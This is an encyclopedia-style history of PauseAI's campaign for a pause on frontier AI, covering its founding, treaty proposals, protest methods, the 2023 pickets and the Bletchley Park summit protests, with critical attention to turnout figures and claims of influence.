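# PauseAI's coordinated international protests, 2023 to 2025

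## What PauseAI is and how its protests are organized

PauseAI is an international network of volunteers who campaign for a halt to the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Joep Meindertsma, the head of a software firm, founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Over the next two and a half years, its members protested outside AI companies' offices and government buildings, and around three intergovernmental summits on AI, sometimes in a dozen or more cities at once. The crowds were mostly small, but the network argues that small protests are worth holding.

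### Founding and demands

The idea of a pause predated the PauseAI network by only weeks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest language model from the American company OpenAI. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the laboratories carried on. Holly Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US, recalls in *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, that after the letter she saw an approach nobody was trying.

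Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk of human extinction, and began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

The letter had asked for a six-month pause, but before the first summit, PauseAI (2023) called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It also addressed this demand to governments, because it does not expect any company or country to stop alone while its rivals continue.

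In the proposal that PauseAI (2024) dated 9 October 2024, all members of the United Nations would sign a treaty and set up an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve every deployment of a new model. It would also have to approve training runs above a certain size, for which the proposal gives one billion parameters as an example (parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Above a higher line, nobody could train a general system at all unless its safety could be guaranteed. A model would cross that line if it met any one of these tests:

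- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt from the ban. To detect violations, inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centers and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI concedes that there may be no way to make very powerful AI safe, in which case the ban would be permanent.

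Four months later PauseAI (2025) revised the text. The headline no longer mentioned GPT-4 and now asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI kept the two numerical limits but replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4 had scored about the same, so the threshold had barely changed since 2023, while companies were already selling models that exceeded it. Under these terms, such a company could not have trained even a model equal to its current product without a guarantee of safety. To reach a treaty, PauseAI now wanted a new, fast negotiation that included both the United States and China and gave no country a veto, because the summits had so far produced nothing legally binding.

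### Why the protests followed the summits

Governments held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 and the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The third took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*.

The network is interested in these meetings because the pause it demands would require a treaty, and countries need somewhere to negotiate one. The pause has to be international because countries race one another much as companies do. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lived pollutants.

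Before there were summits to protest at, PauseAI's main aim was to persuade one government to hold one. The British government announced the Bletchley meeting on 7 June 2023, two to three weeks after PauseAI's first protests in the second half of May. PauseAI says the interval was five weeks, which does not match the dates on its own list of protests, and it gives no evidence that the protests influenced the decision.

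Once the AI summits became a series, each one gave organizers something specific to ask for. On 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit, they wanted ministers to attend, which some had not planned to do, and to open talks on a treaty. They had lower hopes for Paris. France had dropped the word "safety" from the title, naming the event the AI Action Summit, and PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks. PauseAI still called a protest, though it thought the summit increasingly unlikely to lead to the rules it wanted.

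### How volunteers make a protest

One person usually starts each PauseAI protest. On its list of past events, PauseAI invites readers to "take ownership of a protest" in their own city and offers to help. International protests also had a central Protest team, which Elmore led in 2024. The team was responsible for setting dates, working out a clear message and supplying local organizers with materials and training.

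In a public guide, PauseAI advises volunteers to choose a place that fits the message, such as a company's headquarters, a parliament or a ministry, and if possible a date on which something relevant is happening there. The protest should have "a clear ask". This can be a pause, but PauseAI suggests something narrower when there is an opportunity, such as asking a particular politician to publicly support a pause. A press release is optional. Volunteers then create a page on PauseAI's website and an event page where people can register, and post about the protest on social media about two weeks ahead and again the day before. Handing out flyers works best exactly a week before the protest, at the same place and time, because people who pass by then may well do so again.

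PauseAI advises organizers to message journalists 24 to 48 hours before the protest, with the press release and an offer of interviews. Much of its other advice concerns how the event will look in the media. Signs should be short, legible and preferably orange, the network's color. They should not include swearing, since newspapers often will not print it. Someone who is not taking part should film. Photographers should crop closely to "make it feel more crowded", so attendance should not be estimated from an organizer's pictures. PauseAI refunds printing costs, offers small grants for bigger props, and recommends going for drinks after the protest.

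Everyone who takes part in a PauseAI protest accepts a code of conduct with eight pledges. Protesters promise not to be physically or verbally aggressive, to obey local and national law, to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety, and to report anyone who breaks the code. The last pledge, "Action over doom", commits them to talk about solutions. In practice the code rules out blockades and trespass, and campaigners were arguing over this limit by the May 2024 protests.

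PauseAI's strictness is partly tactical. It believes that peaceful protest can shift opinion and policy and that only violence makes a protest backfire. In April 2025 PauseAI stated flatly in the guide that there is no backfire effect unless the protest is violent. The guide now says there is "no evidence" of one, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

### The theory of change

PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, which explains how the group's activities should lead to a pause, starts from the view that the arguments have largely been won. PauseAI says 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important, and it believes that most of the public already wants AI to slow down. It blames the lack of a pause on competition between companies and between countries, a general failure to notice how fast the technology is moving, and the difficulty of grasping a danger this large.

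PauseAI sees two ways to bring about a pause, the treaty or a halt in the supply of chips, which a few firms control. Nvidia designs nearly all the processors used to train large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. PauseAI argues that if any of these firms stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. The protests focused mostly on the treaty. PauseAI's list of events up to February 2024 names AI companies, ministries and parliaments as targets but no chip company.

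Protest is one of four activities in PauseAI's plan, along with recruiting, lobbying and informing the public. It is meant to raise awareness, bring in members and give existing members a sense of belonging. According to the plan, protests don't need to be large, because the subject is new enough that even small ones get good coverage.

PauseAI's leaders have since described the purpose of the protests differently. Matilda da Rui, deputy director of the British branch, and Maxime Fournes, chief executive of the coordinating body, wrote a fundraising appeal in 2026 titled *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They call protests "signalling devices" that show politicians how large and how serious a body of voters is. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, for whom a movement registers with political leaders through its worthiness, unity, numbers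 and commitment. Their example is a single conversation in 2026, after the protests of 2023 to 2025, with a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support before acting.

A newspaper may cover a protest by a handful of people because their cause is unfamiliar, but a politician who sees the same protest may well conclude that few voters care. So a small protest can succeed under the older plan by getting coverage, yet fail under the newer one by not persuading politicians. The network followed the older plan for most of the period.

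### PauseAI Global, PauseAI UK and PauseAI US

Three organizations with nearly the same name organized most of the protests covered here. PauseAI Global coordinates the network. It grew out of a Discord chat server that Meindertsma set up in 2023, where the first members met for weekly calls. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries, and by late 2025 there were 15 national chapters, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The network was always short of money, and Da Rui and Fournes put total spending over the first three years at under $600,000. They also describe an early leadership of around twenty people, with a different subset attending each meeting. Fournes, until then head of the French chapter, replaced Meindertsma as chief executive in December 2025. Only after that did the network adopt the formal structure of a federation,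 with a charter and a brand licence that the center can revoke.

PauseAI UK was a division of PauseAI Global throughout the period. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, its director, Miller (2026), reports that Global had paid all of the UK group's staff costs and other expenses, and that the UK group was only then becoming a separate legal entity that would raise its own funds.

PauseAI US's place in the network is less clear. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies Elmore as its founder and executive director, and Miller describes it as fully independent, collaborating only informally with the other chapters. But Elmore ran the international Protest team in 2024, and at the end of 2025 PauseAI's *About Us* still listed her in the network's leadership and gave PauseAI US as an example of its national organizations. American protests therefore used the same name as the others and often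 took place on the same date, but were under different management.

The arrangement broke down in 2026, when PauseAI Global emailed its supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". In the email, which a volunteer posted under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI Global objected that attacks on people's character went against the commitment to nonviolence. Several readers who disliked Elmore's manner thought this was a poor reason. The dispute came after the protests of 2023 to 2025, but it has affected what each side has written about them since.

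### Reading the figures

Turnout figures depend on who counted and how. Miller warns that his are rough. Because people arrive and leave at different times, he tries to give the largest number present at any one moment, which is lower than the total who came that day. For a march in London in February 2026 he gives about 300, while Pull the Plug, which organized it with PauseAI UK, estimated 500. He adds that attendance always tracks the work that goes into organizing. A bigger crowd may therefore reflect more organizing work as much as greater public concern.

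A sign-up count is the number of people who registered on an event page. Registration is free, and not everyone who registers attends. The page for PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), a training conference for volunteers, lists 96 people as having gone, whereas Miller remembers around 60 volunteers. The two figures may not cover exactly the same people, but a gap of more than a third is reason enough to report registrations and attendance separately.

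An announced location is a city that an organizer lists before the day of a protest. The post *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* listed seven locations in six countries for 21 October 2023. It was published the day before, so both the list and the claim that the protest would be the largest ever were made before anyone had gathered. In another version of its list, PauseAI marks a protest planned for 18 July 2023 at the United Nations in New York as cancelled.

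The number of protests depends on how they are counted. PauseAI lists fifteen up to February 2024, but it labels two of them "not officially PauseAI", one at University College London on 24 May 2023 and one in San Francisco on 29 September. The list has a single entry for the international protest of 21 October, which took place in multiple cities.

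## The first pickets, May to August 2023

PauseAI lists eleven protests between May and August 2023, six of them in London. The only known counts are of two people outside Google DeepMind and five outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. These are the entries on the list that PauseAI keeps, with the targets filled in from its event pages:

| Date | City | Target or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 22 May | London | Google DeepMind |
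| 20 May | San Francisco | OpenAI |
| 23 May | Brussels | Microsoft |
| 24 May | London | Talk by Sam Altman of OpenAI at University College London |
| 3 June | New York | United Nations headquarters |
| 8 June | London | The prime minister, from Parliament Square |
| 16 June | Melbourne | Another talk by Altman |
| 29 June | London | Office for AI |
| 13 July | London | Foreign Office |
| 18 July | London | Foreign Office |
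| 11 August | The Hague | The Dutch government |

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from 19 May

Alistair Stewart, a master's student at University College London (UCL), planned four days of protest under PauseAI's name and code of conduct. According to the schedule that PauseAI (2023) published, the protesters would gather at the offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in King's Cross, London, on Friday lunchtime and Monday evening. Over the weekend they would stand outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good, where they hoped to find recruits. Stewart wanted up to 30 people and was considering a weekly protest.

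The protest called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Stewart's draft slogans included "Solve alignment first" (alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend) and a question about whether AI would kill off humans as humans had killed off the Neanderthals. He did not know which messages would work on passers-by, so he decided not to print placards in bulk and asked people to make their own. He planned to hand out printed copies of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He wanted the tone to be informative and even humorous, and he told people to stay on the public pavement.

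Far fewer than 30 people seem to have come. Loubser's July 2025 article in the Islington Tribune, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, describes a "two-man protest" by Stewart and Joseph Miller, who later became director of PauseAI UK. Valentine Jones writes in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* that the two men put up a PauseAI banner and gave away academic papers and chocolate brownies from a table. Both journalists wrote about two years later and neither gives the date of the protest, so other people may have joined on another day or at the conference.

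The Tribune reported the protest, and on 24 May 2023 Politico mentioned it in one sentence of a longer article about Brussels. Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, leaves out the Politico mention and calls the Tribune the only news outlet to report the protest.

The same sentence in Politico confirms that people also protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The organizers had announced in *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) that the picket would last three days, starting at 1 p.m. on 20 May. They wanted an international summit on AI safety for the public as well as policymakers. PauseAI's list gives only the opening date, so the picket may have been shorter than planned.

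### Microsoft in Brussels, 23 May

On Tuesday 23 May, Microsoft was holding an event about AI at its center on Rue Montoyer, near the European Parliament. PauseAI called a protest outside from 11:45 to 13:00. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and PauseAI (2023) argued that the company was in a race with Google and Anthropic that rewarded companies for making AI more capable and for spending little effort on safety. PauseAI thought Microsoft was well placed to support a pause, but its main demand was that governments, and the European Union in particular, organize a summit on the risks of AI.

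PauseAI explained its reasoning in a press release in Dutch and English. It said that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI would end humanity at 10% or more, and that nobody would board an aircraft if half its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. More than 27,000 people had signed the open letter, yet no company seemed willing to stop. PauseAI made its usual argument that neither companies nor countries would pause alone, and concluded that governments needed a summit. It did not explain how a meeting would overcome the rivalry between them.

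Five people attended the Brussels demonstration, according to the Politico article *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023). One carried a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Volpicelli called the group "small but devoted" and the demonstration "puny".

He also described some of the protesters. Ruben Dieleman worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation that studies threats to humanity's survival. Another was a robotics student who would not give his name. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, said that most members worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. The group was then a few weeks old, and about 140 people had joined its Discord server.

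Microsoft responded that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone who builds or uses the technology has a duty to do so responsibly. It did not address the idea of a pause. Meindertsma sought contact with officials from the start, well before the network had drawn a crowd. He had arranged to meet an official from a European commissioner's private office that same day, but the meeting was postponed.

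PauseAI calls its Brussels protest its "first public action", though its own list includes a London protest four days earlier and a San Francisco protest three days earlier. The earlier dates are reliable, because Volpicelli, writing the day after Brussels, already described protests in both cities. The London protest was PauseAI's from the start, since Stewart's plan used the network's logo and code of conduct and referred to "this first protest". PauseAI most likely puts Brussels first because its account of its history centers on its founder, Meindertsma. Brussels seems to have been the first protest he led himself, and it was also the one the international press covered.

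### Sam Altman at University College London, 24 May

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was touring Europe to meet heads of government. On 24 May he spoke at UCL, where hundreds of people queued to hear him. The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* reported "a handful" of protesters at the entrance. They held signs saying "don't build AGI" and gave out leaflets asking OpenAI to stop trying.

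One protester, the Oxford student Gideon Futerman, said that if Altman's predictions were exaggerated, OpenAI was still promoting systems that already did harm, and if they were right, the dangers were much greater. Stewart, who was also there, thought Altman's picture of a prosperous future might be correct but was too uncertain to gamble on.

After the talk, Altman spoke to the protesters outside for about a minute. He said that OpenAI develops safeguards alongside new capabilities. Stewart told The Verge that he left the conversation "slightly more worried". Few of PauseAI's later protests brought campaigners face to face with the head of the company they were protesting.

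Sources differ on whether this was a PauseAI protest. PauseAI marks it as unofficial on its list. Samoylov (2023), in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, the newsletter of an allied group, credits PauseAI with it and adds that it made headlines on BBC News. The Verge's article does not mention PauseAI, yet PauseAI includes The Verge in its list of media coverage, most likely for this article. The confusion is understandable, since Stewart organized for PauseAI in London and the protesters' demand was close to the network's own. A strict count would exclude this protest, leaving ten by PauseAI that summer.

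### From New York to The Hague

PauseAI planned a candlelit vigil outside the United Nations in New York at sunset on Saturday 3 June. It gave the event a gentler tone than the pickets, calling it a vigil "of hope". Most of the press release repeated the Brussels text word for word, including the aircraft comparison, and it ended with the same request for a summit.

Four days later the British government granted that request by announcing that it would host a summit in the autumn. PauseAI had already called a protest in Parliament Square for the next day, 8 June. Its index of event pages still gives the purpose as "to demand a summit", but the press release (PauseAI, 2023) now asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to put a pause at the top of the summit's agenda and to halt development before the summit met. PauseAI thought even a temporary halt by Britain and the United States alone would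 be a huge step.

Eight days later Altman spoke in Melbourne, and PauseAI timed one protest session for when the audience arrived and another for when it left. The press release largely repeated the London one, with the Australian government in place of Sunak. Michael Huang organized the protest and "several activists" took part, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*.

PauseAI returned to Westminster on 29 June, this time to the Office for AI, the government unit responsible for AI policy. Sunak had just set up an AI safety taskforce with an initial £100 million and put Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written in the Financial Times that spring that the race to "God-like AI" must slow down. But Sunak had also said the taskforce should "dramatically speed up" Britain's AI capability, and PauseAI objected that this contradicted Hogarth's warning.

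PauseAI asked Britain to pause first and set an example, which it said would make a global pause far more likely. Five weeks earlier, in Brussels, it had argued that national pauses were difficult because no country wants to be first. The two statements can both be true, but the earlier one gave Sunak a good reason to refuse. The only reasons PauseAI gave for why Britain would be an exception were the country's concentration of AI safety experts and its role as host of the summit.

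On 13 July, PauseAI protesters gathered outside the Foreign Office in London ahead of the United Nations Security Council's first discussion of AI, which the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, was to chair on 18 July. In its press release, PauseAI argued that the Council was one of the very few bodies in which countries could agree on a treaty. It also attacked Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, for saying that AI "is not itself an actor". PauseAI took this to mean that she did not understand the technology, since it mainly fears systems that act on their own. The protesters came back on 18 July while the Council was meeting, as PauseAI announced in a post that day. A companion protest in New York did not go ahead.

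The last protest of the season took place in The Hague on 11 August, about a month later than first planned. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, activists made speeches, handed out flyers, talked to residents and asked the Dutch government to prioritize reducing the risks of AI. The newsletter also told readers to expect international protests before the British summit.

Newsletters and posts by allies are the main evidence that the later protests took place. They describe several as "powerful" but give no numbers. After the first week, the only indication of size is a mention of "several activists" in Melbourne.

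### From pickets to profiles

Several things helped the five protesters in Brussels get a long article in Politico. They chose a Microsoft event in a city where Politico has a large newsroom, in a week when Google's chief executive was there to see legislators and Altman was elsewhere in Europe meeting heads of government. The European Union was also negotiating its AI Act. Volpicelli used the picket to introduce that larger story. He also had an unusual subject in Meindertsma, and he pointed out that the group's demands already had powerful supporters, including Elon Musk and members of the European Parliament.

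Five weeks later WIRED published Meaker's (2023) profile, *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction*, which also ran in the magazine's September print issue as *Safety First*. Meaker opens with the founder's state of mind rather than a protest. On a video call from his home in Utrecht, Meindertsma tells her that he cries every other day. But the online headline calls PauseAI a "protest group", a description it owed to the pickets. The print edition's introduction calls the group's warnings "far-fetched, but not that far-fetched", which is more respectful than "rag-tag" but hardly an endorsement.

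The attention spread to the Netherlands, where the newspaper NRC wrote about Meindertsma and other activists. The following month he was due to speak in Amsterdam, at an event Pakhuis de Zwijger announced in *PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma*. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Dieleman worked, was also involved in the event.

Politico is the only outlet from these months that PauseAI connects with a single protest, so it is harder to judge what the protests contributed to the rest of the coverage. PauseAI's press page also lists Euronews, Fortune and Infosecurity Magazine, but without headlines or dates, so the Euronews piece cannot be matched to a particular protest. The first entry on the page is a Time article that PauseAI says it wrote itself.

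*Go Mobilize*, an essay comparing AI protests with the earlier campaign against genetically modified crops, argues that small AI protests have received "outsized" coverage. That is plainly true of the Brussels protest in May 2023 and probably true of the one at UCL that month, though the journalists at UCL had come to hear Altman. PauseAI links to no press reports of its London protests in June and July. One explanation is that the early coverage depended on novelty and on famous company executives being nearby, and a picket outside a ministry had neither.

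### Did the protests bring about the British summit?

PauseAI's largest early claim concerns the Bletchley Park summit, which the British government announced "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest", according to PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*. That sentence directly follows PauseAI's goal of persuading a government to hold a summit, which suggests that the protests caused the decision, although PauseAI does not say this outright.

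The 7 June announcement came 19 days after the protest at Google DeepMind began and 15 days after the Brussels protest. Five weeks before the announcement was 3 May, but PauseAI lists no protest that early. PauseAI may have counted the five weeks from its own founding. According to Volpicelli, Meindertsma launched the group about a month before the Brussels protest, while PauseAI dates its founding to May. A founding at the start of May would fit the five-week interval.

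The shorter interval makes the claim less plausible, because governments normally need time to agree internally on such a meeting and consult their allies. The protests before 7 June also had other targets. Stewart's list of slogans for Google DeepMind did include "Global AI summit, now", but he was protesting against a company. In Brussels the campaigners appealed chiefly to the European Union, and in New York to governments in general. PauseAI first appealed directly to Sunak on 8 June, after he had agreed to hold the summit.

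Sunak was also hearing about AI from people with far more influence:

- The open letter had been public since March, and in April members of the European Parliament called for an international conference on AI, before PauseAI had held a single protest.
- Altman was in London on 24 May, telling his audience at UCL that superintelligence would need global rules and that governments should treat it at least as seriously as nuclear material.
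- About a week before the announcement, hundreds of scientists and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Sunak had met the heads of AI companies, and had said in public that his government was looking at the question carefully and that Britain was well placed to lead.
- Marc Warner, a member of the government's own AI Council, was warning that it might have to ban the most powerful systems.

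The protests could still have had some influence on Britain's decision to hold a summit. The one at UCL is the most likely to have done so, because it took place in London and, if Samoylov is right about the BBC, drew national attention. But those protesters were asking OpenAI to stop building AGI, not asking Britain for a summit, and PauseAI does not count the event as its own. Evidence of influence would have to come from inside the government, such as an official who remembered the protests or a document that mentioned them, and PauseAI has produced none. The dates show only that PauseAI was asking for a summit before Britain announced one, and that others had asked before PauseAI.

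Stewart was more modest when he spoke to Foot that October (*New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, 2023). He said he had become slightly more optimistic about politicians because the government seemed to be taking AI seriously compared with other administrations. He did not credit the protests with the change, and described the protesters' job as saying that "we are not doing enough".

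## The October 2023 protests and the Bletchley Park summit

On 21 October 2023, PauseAI tried for the first time to hold protests in several countries on the same day. On 1 November, its members protested outside Bletchley Park, where governments were meeting for the first day of the British summit. The summit's organizer had rejected PauseAI's main demand before either protest.

### Seven locations or eight countries

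Announcements of the October protest differ on the number of countries involved. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a supporters' post from 12 October, advertised "the biggest AI protest ever" in seven countries. PauseAI's press release (2023) gave the number as eight. Elmore (2023) listed seven locations in six countries in *TOMORROW*, a forum post from the day before the protest.

| City | Elmore's list | Press release | Known turnout |
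|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | yes | yes | 30 to 40, from a participant |
| London | yes | yes | no count |
| The Hague | yes | yes | no count |
| Melbourne | yes | yes | no count |
| Ottawa | yes | yes | no count |
| Copenhagen | yes | yes | no count |
| Boston | yes | no | no count |
| Jerusalem | no | yes | no count |
| Berlin | no | yes | no count |

Elmore's list is probably the more accurate record of what took place. PauseAI wrote in the press release that the summit was two weeks away, so it probably drafted the release around the middle of October. It also put Elmore's seven locations at the top of its own event page, each with a link to an event or its organizers, and seems to have left the older release unchanged underneath. Jerusalem and Germany had been on the list since September, along with Brussels and Italy. PauseAI did not explain why any of them dropped out. The war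 that began in Israel on 7 October could explain Jerusalem's absence but hardly the others.

In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore said there had been seven protests around the world. That matches her list, but she had spent the day in San Francisco and may have been repeating the plan. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), the allied group, also told its subscribers that the protests had gone ahead and directed them to speeches and highlights on its LinkedIn page, but it named no cities and gave no numbers. The evidence for the six protests outside San Francisco is thin, and nobody seems to have published a count for any of them.

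The San Francisco protest is better documented. Elmore shared photographs and a two-minute video of it, showing protesters in orange shirts in a park. A participant put the turnout at 30 to 40 in a reply to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the copy of Elmore's post on the discussion site LessWrong. The same person guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past over two hours. Perhaps a quarter of the groups on foot took a flyer, and an occasional driver honked in support.

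The participant was not an organizer and doubted that the protest had achieved much, so they had little reason to inflate the numbers. San Francisco alone drew more people than any earlier AI safety protest with a known count, so the claim to be the largest yet is probably true. But the participant already knew roughly 80% of the protesters from the Bay Area's circles of AI safety researchers and effective altruists. By that estimate, only six to eight people came from outside those circles.

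### A demand for each audience

PauseAI made the same three sets of demands on both dates. It asked policymakers not to let any company build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It argued that regulations and hardware limits should apply before a company starts training a model, because new capabilities are very hard to stop from spreading once they exist. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone. And it asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth and to "be the adult in the room".

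PauseAI cited polls as evidence of public support. More than 70% of respondents wanted AI to slow down, and more than 60% wanted governments to prevent superintelligence. However, answering a poll takes much less commitment than campaigning. A British petition for a worldwide moratorium, which Campaign for AI Safety was promoting at the time, had 48 signatures.

PauseAI based its case for urgency on forecasts. Joep Meindertsma said that in 2020 forecasters had expected human-level AI in 2055 and that they now expected it in 2026. Before the Bletchley protest, PauseAI accused the British government of relying on estimates that predated ChatGPT and so planning as if it had many years.

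Some sympathizers disagreed with the choice of demand. One LessWrong user thought left-wing activists would find a limit on models stronger than GPT-4 far too mild and would ask why PauseAI did not want GPT-4 deleted. Another preferred to stop the manufacture of advanced chips. Elmore replied that she was interested in campaigning on hardware later. This protest targeted the governments attending the summit, so PauseAI asked them to limit the computing power that companies could use for training.

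The government had already publicly rejected a pause. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit and its organizer, had said that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. PauseAI knew this when it protested, because it quoted both remarks in its press releases for 21 October and 1 November.

Like Clifford, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had modest aims. In September he told a conference in Washington that one summit could never change the world but could "create an institutional framework" for AI safety, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who had organized the open letter in March, was more optimistic than PauseAI. He told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" about the British process as a way of slowing AI down.

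### Doubts about protesting

The people most likely to come on 21 October were divided over whether protesting was a good idea. Most of *The International PauseAI Protest* is a list of thirteen open questions, which is unusual for a call to protest. Seven are about the pause itself, including one on "hardware overhang", the risk that if chips kept improving while training was paused, companies might make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended.

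The other six concern campaigning, which could go well or badly whether or not a pause is a good idea. Calling for a pause might push companies to try harder on safety even if the pause itself would do harm, and campaigning for a beneficial pause might still make companies hostile or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Protests might use up the goodwill that safety advocates had built inside governments and laboratories, or give politicians the public backing they needed to regulate. The post leaves these questions open and ends by noting that everyone must still choose whether to attend.

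One critic on LessWrong argued against protesting, saying that it works as well for bad causes as for good ones and ties a movement to positions it may later need to abandon. The critic added that protest reduces an argument to what fits on a poster, and that anyone with a background in AI safety could do more good by reading papers or running experiments. The critic also saw no need to raise awareness, believing that almost everyone already knew about the problem.

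Another commenter disputed the last point. In this person's experience, even well-educated people outside the technology industry knew of the extinction risk only from fiction. The commenter argued that people who heard the academic arguments but never saw anyone angry enough to protest would assume that nobody really believed them. This is a good argument for small protests, since even a few dozen people can show that they are serious. But the protests work this way only if others see them, and Elmore expected most people to hear the message afterwards, through pictures and video.

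### Press coverage and the Gaza march

PauseAI's October protest got little press. The day before, the local London newspaper Westminster Extra ran a preview by Foot, who reported that activists were planning their "biggest protest yet" in Parliament Square Gardens at 2 p.m. Alistair Stewart, who had organized the first London protest, spoke to him about job losses, disinformation and government surveillance as well as human extinction. Foot also wrote that world leaders would meet at a secret location in the capital, but PauseAI's press release correctly named Bletchley Park, in Milton Keynes.

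The list of media coverage that PauseAI kept in 2024 has no articles about the day itself, though it has three about a protest at OpenAI in February. Elmore had expected more coverage. She told The Inside View that her September protest at Meta had attracted far more journalists, perhaps because it was the first of its kind in the United States. She also thought a dispute with a company was easier to follow than a gathering in a California park about a meeting in England. But she admitted that she had "not cracked what makes the media interested".

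The London protesters also had to compete for attention with a much larger demonstration. WNYC's *Protesters pack London streets demanding an end to the siege of Gaza* (2023) reported a police estimate that up to 100,000 people marched through the city that day to demand an end to the siege. The march ended in Whitehall, which leads to Parliament Square, and about a thousand police officers were on duty. With a bigger story nearby, reporters could easily have overlooked a small group with placards about AI.

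There is no direct evidence that the march reduced coverage of PauseAI's protest. Elmore did not mention the march when she tried to explain the lack of interest, and it cannot explain why the San Francisco protest also did poorly. The war may have reduced coverage more broadly, since it dominated the news in many countries that month. But PauseAI's London protests in June and July had attracted little attention without such competition.

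### Outside the fence at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley protest took place on a Wednesday. Bletchley Park had closed its grounds to the public from 28 October to 5 November (Bletchley Park, 2023), and the computing museum next door also closed. Rowley covered the protest for the Islington Tribune, the local paper that had reported on PauseAI's first London protest, but could not get close enough to see the grass. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) describes high metal fences, road blocks and dozens of police officers on foot, bicycles and horses.

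The protesters stood in the rain with placards that read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One of them, Kabir Kumar, told Rowley that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to adulthood and did not think the world was on track for that. He expected an AI smarter than humans either to take the resources people need or to make the planet unlivable without caring, and he doubted that the summit would do enough to prevent this.

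The protesters had little chance of speaking to the delegates. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who attended as a guest, recalls in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that everyone had to pass through security between seven and eight in the morning. Protesters who arrived later would have missed most of the delegates, and the fences kept them well away from the building. Sam Altman, by contrast, had come out to talk to the protesters at University College London in May.

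Nobody seems to have counted the protesters at Bletchley either. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* mentions "a small group", which is the only indication of size. PauseAI notes that New Scientist covered the protest, so this one at least was reported in a magazine with an international readership. PauseAI's short account of its own history lists the Bletchley protest as a milestone but omits the larger effort of 21 October.

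Journalists were willing to report criticism of the summit that week. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), compiled by the organizers of a separate open letter about the summit, lists 27 digital items, including several in the Guardian and an exclusive in the Financial Times. PauseAI got less coverage. The letter's organizers had offered a major newspaper the story first, and reporters could quote from a letter without traveling to Milton Keynes.

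### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments released the summit's main statement, the Bletchley Declaration, while the protesters were outside. Officials must have agreed on the text beforehand, so the protest that day could not have changed it. Twenty-nine governments, including the United States, China and the European Union, signed it, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. They agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response. The title of Meyer (2023), *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, summarizes the declaration fairly.

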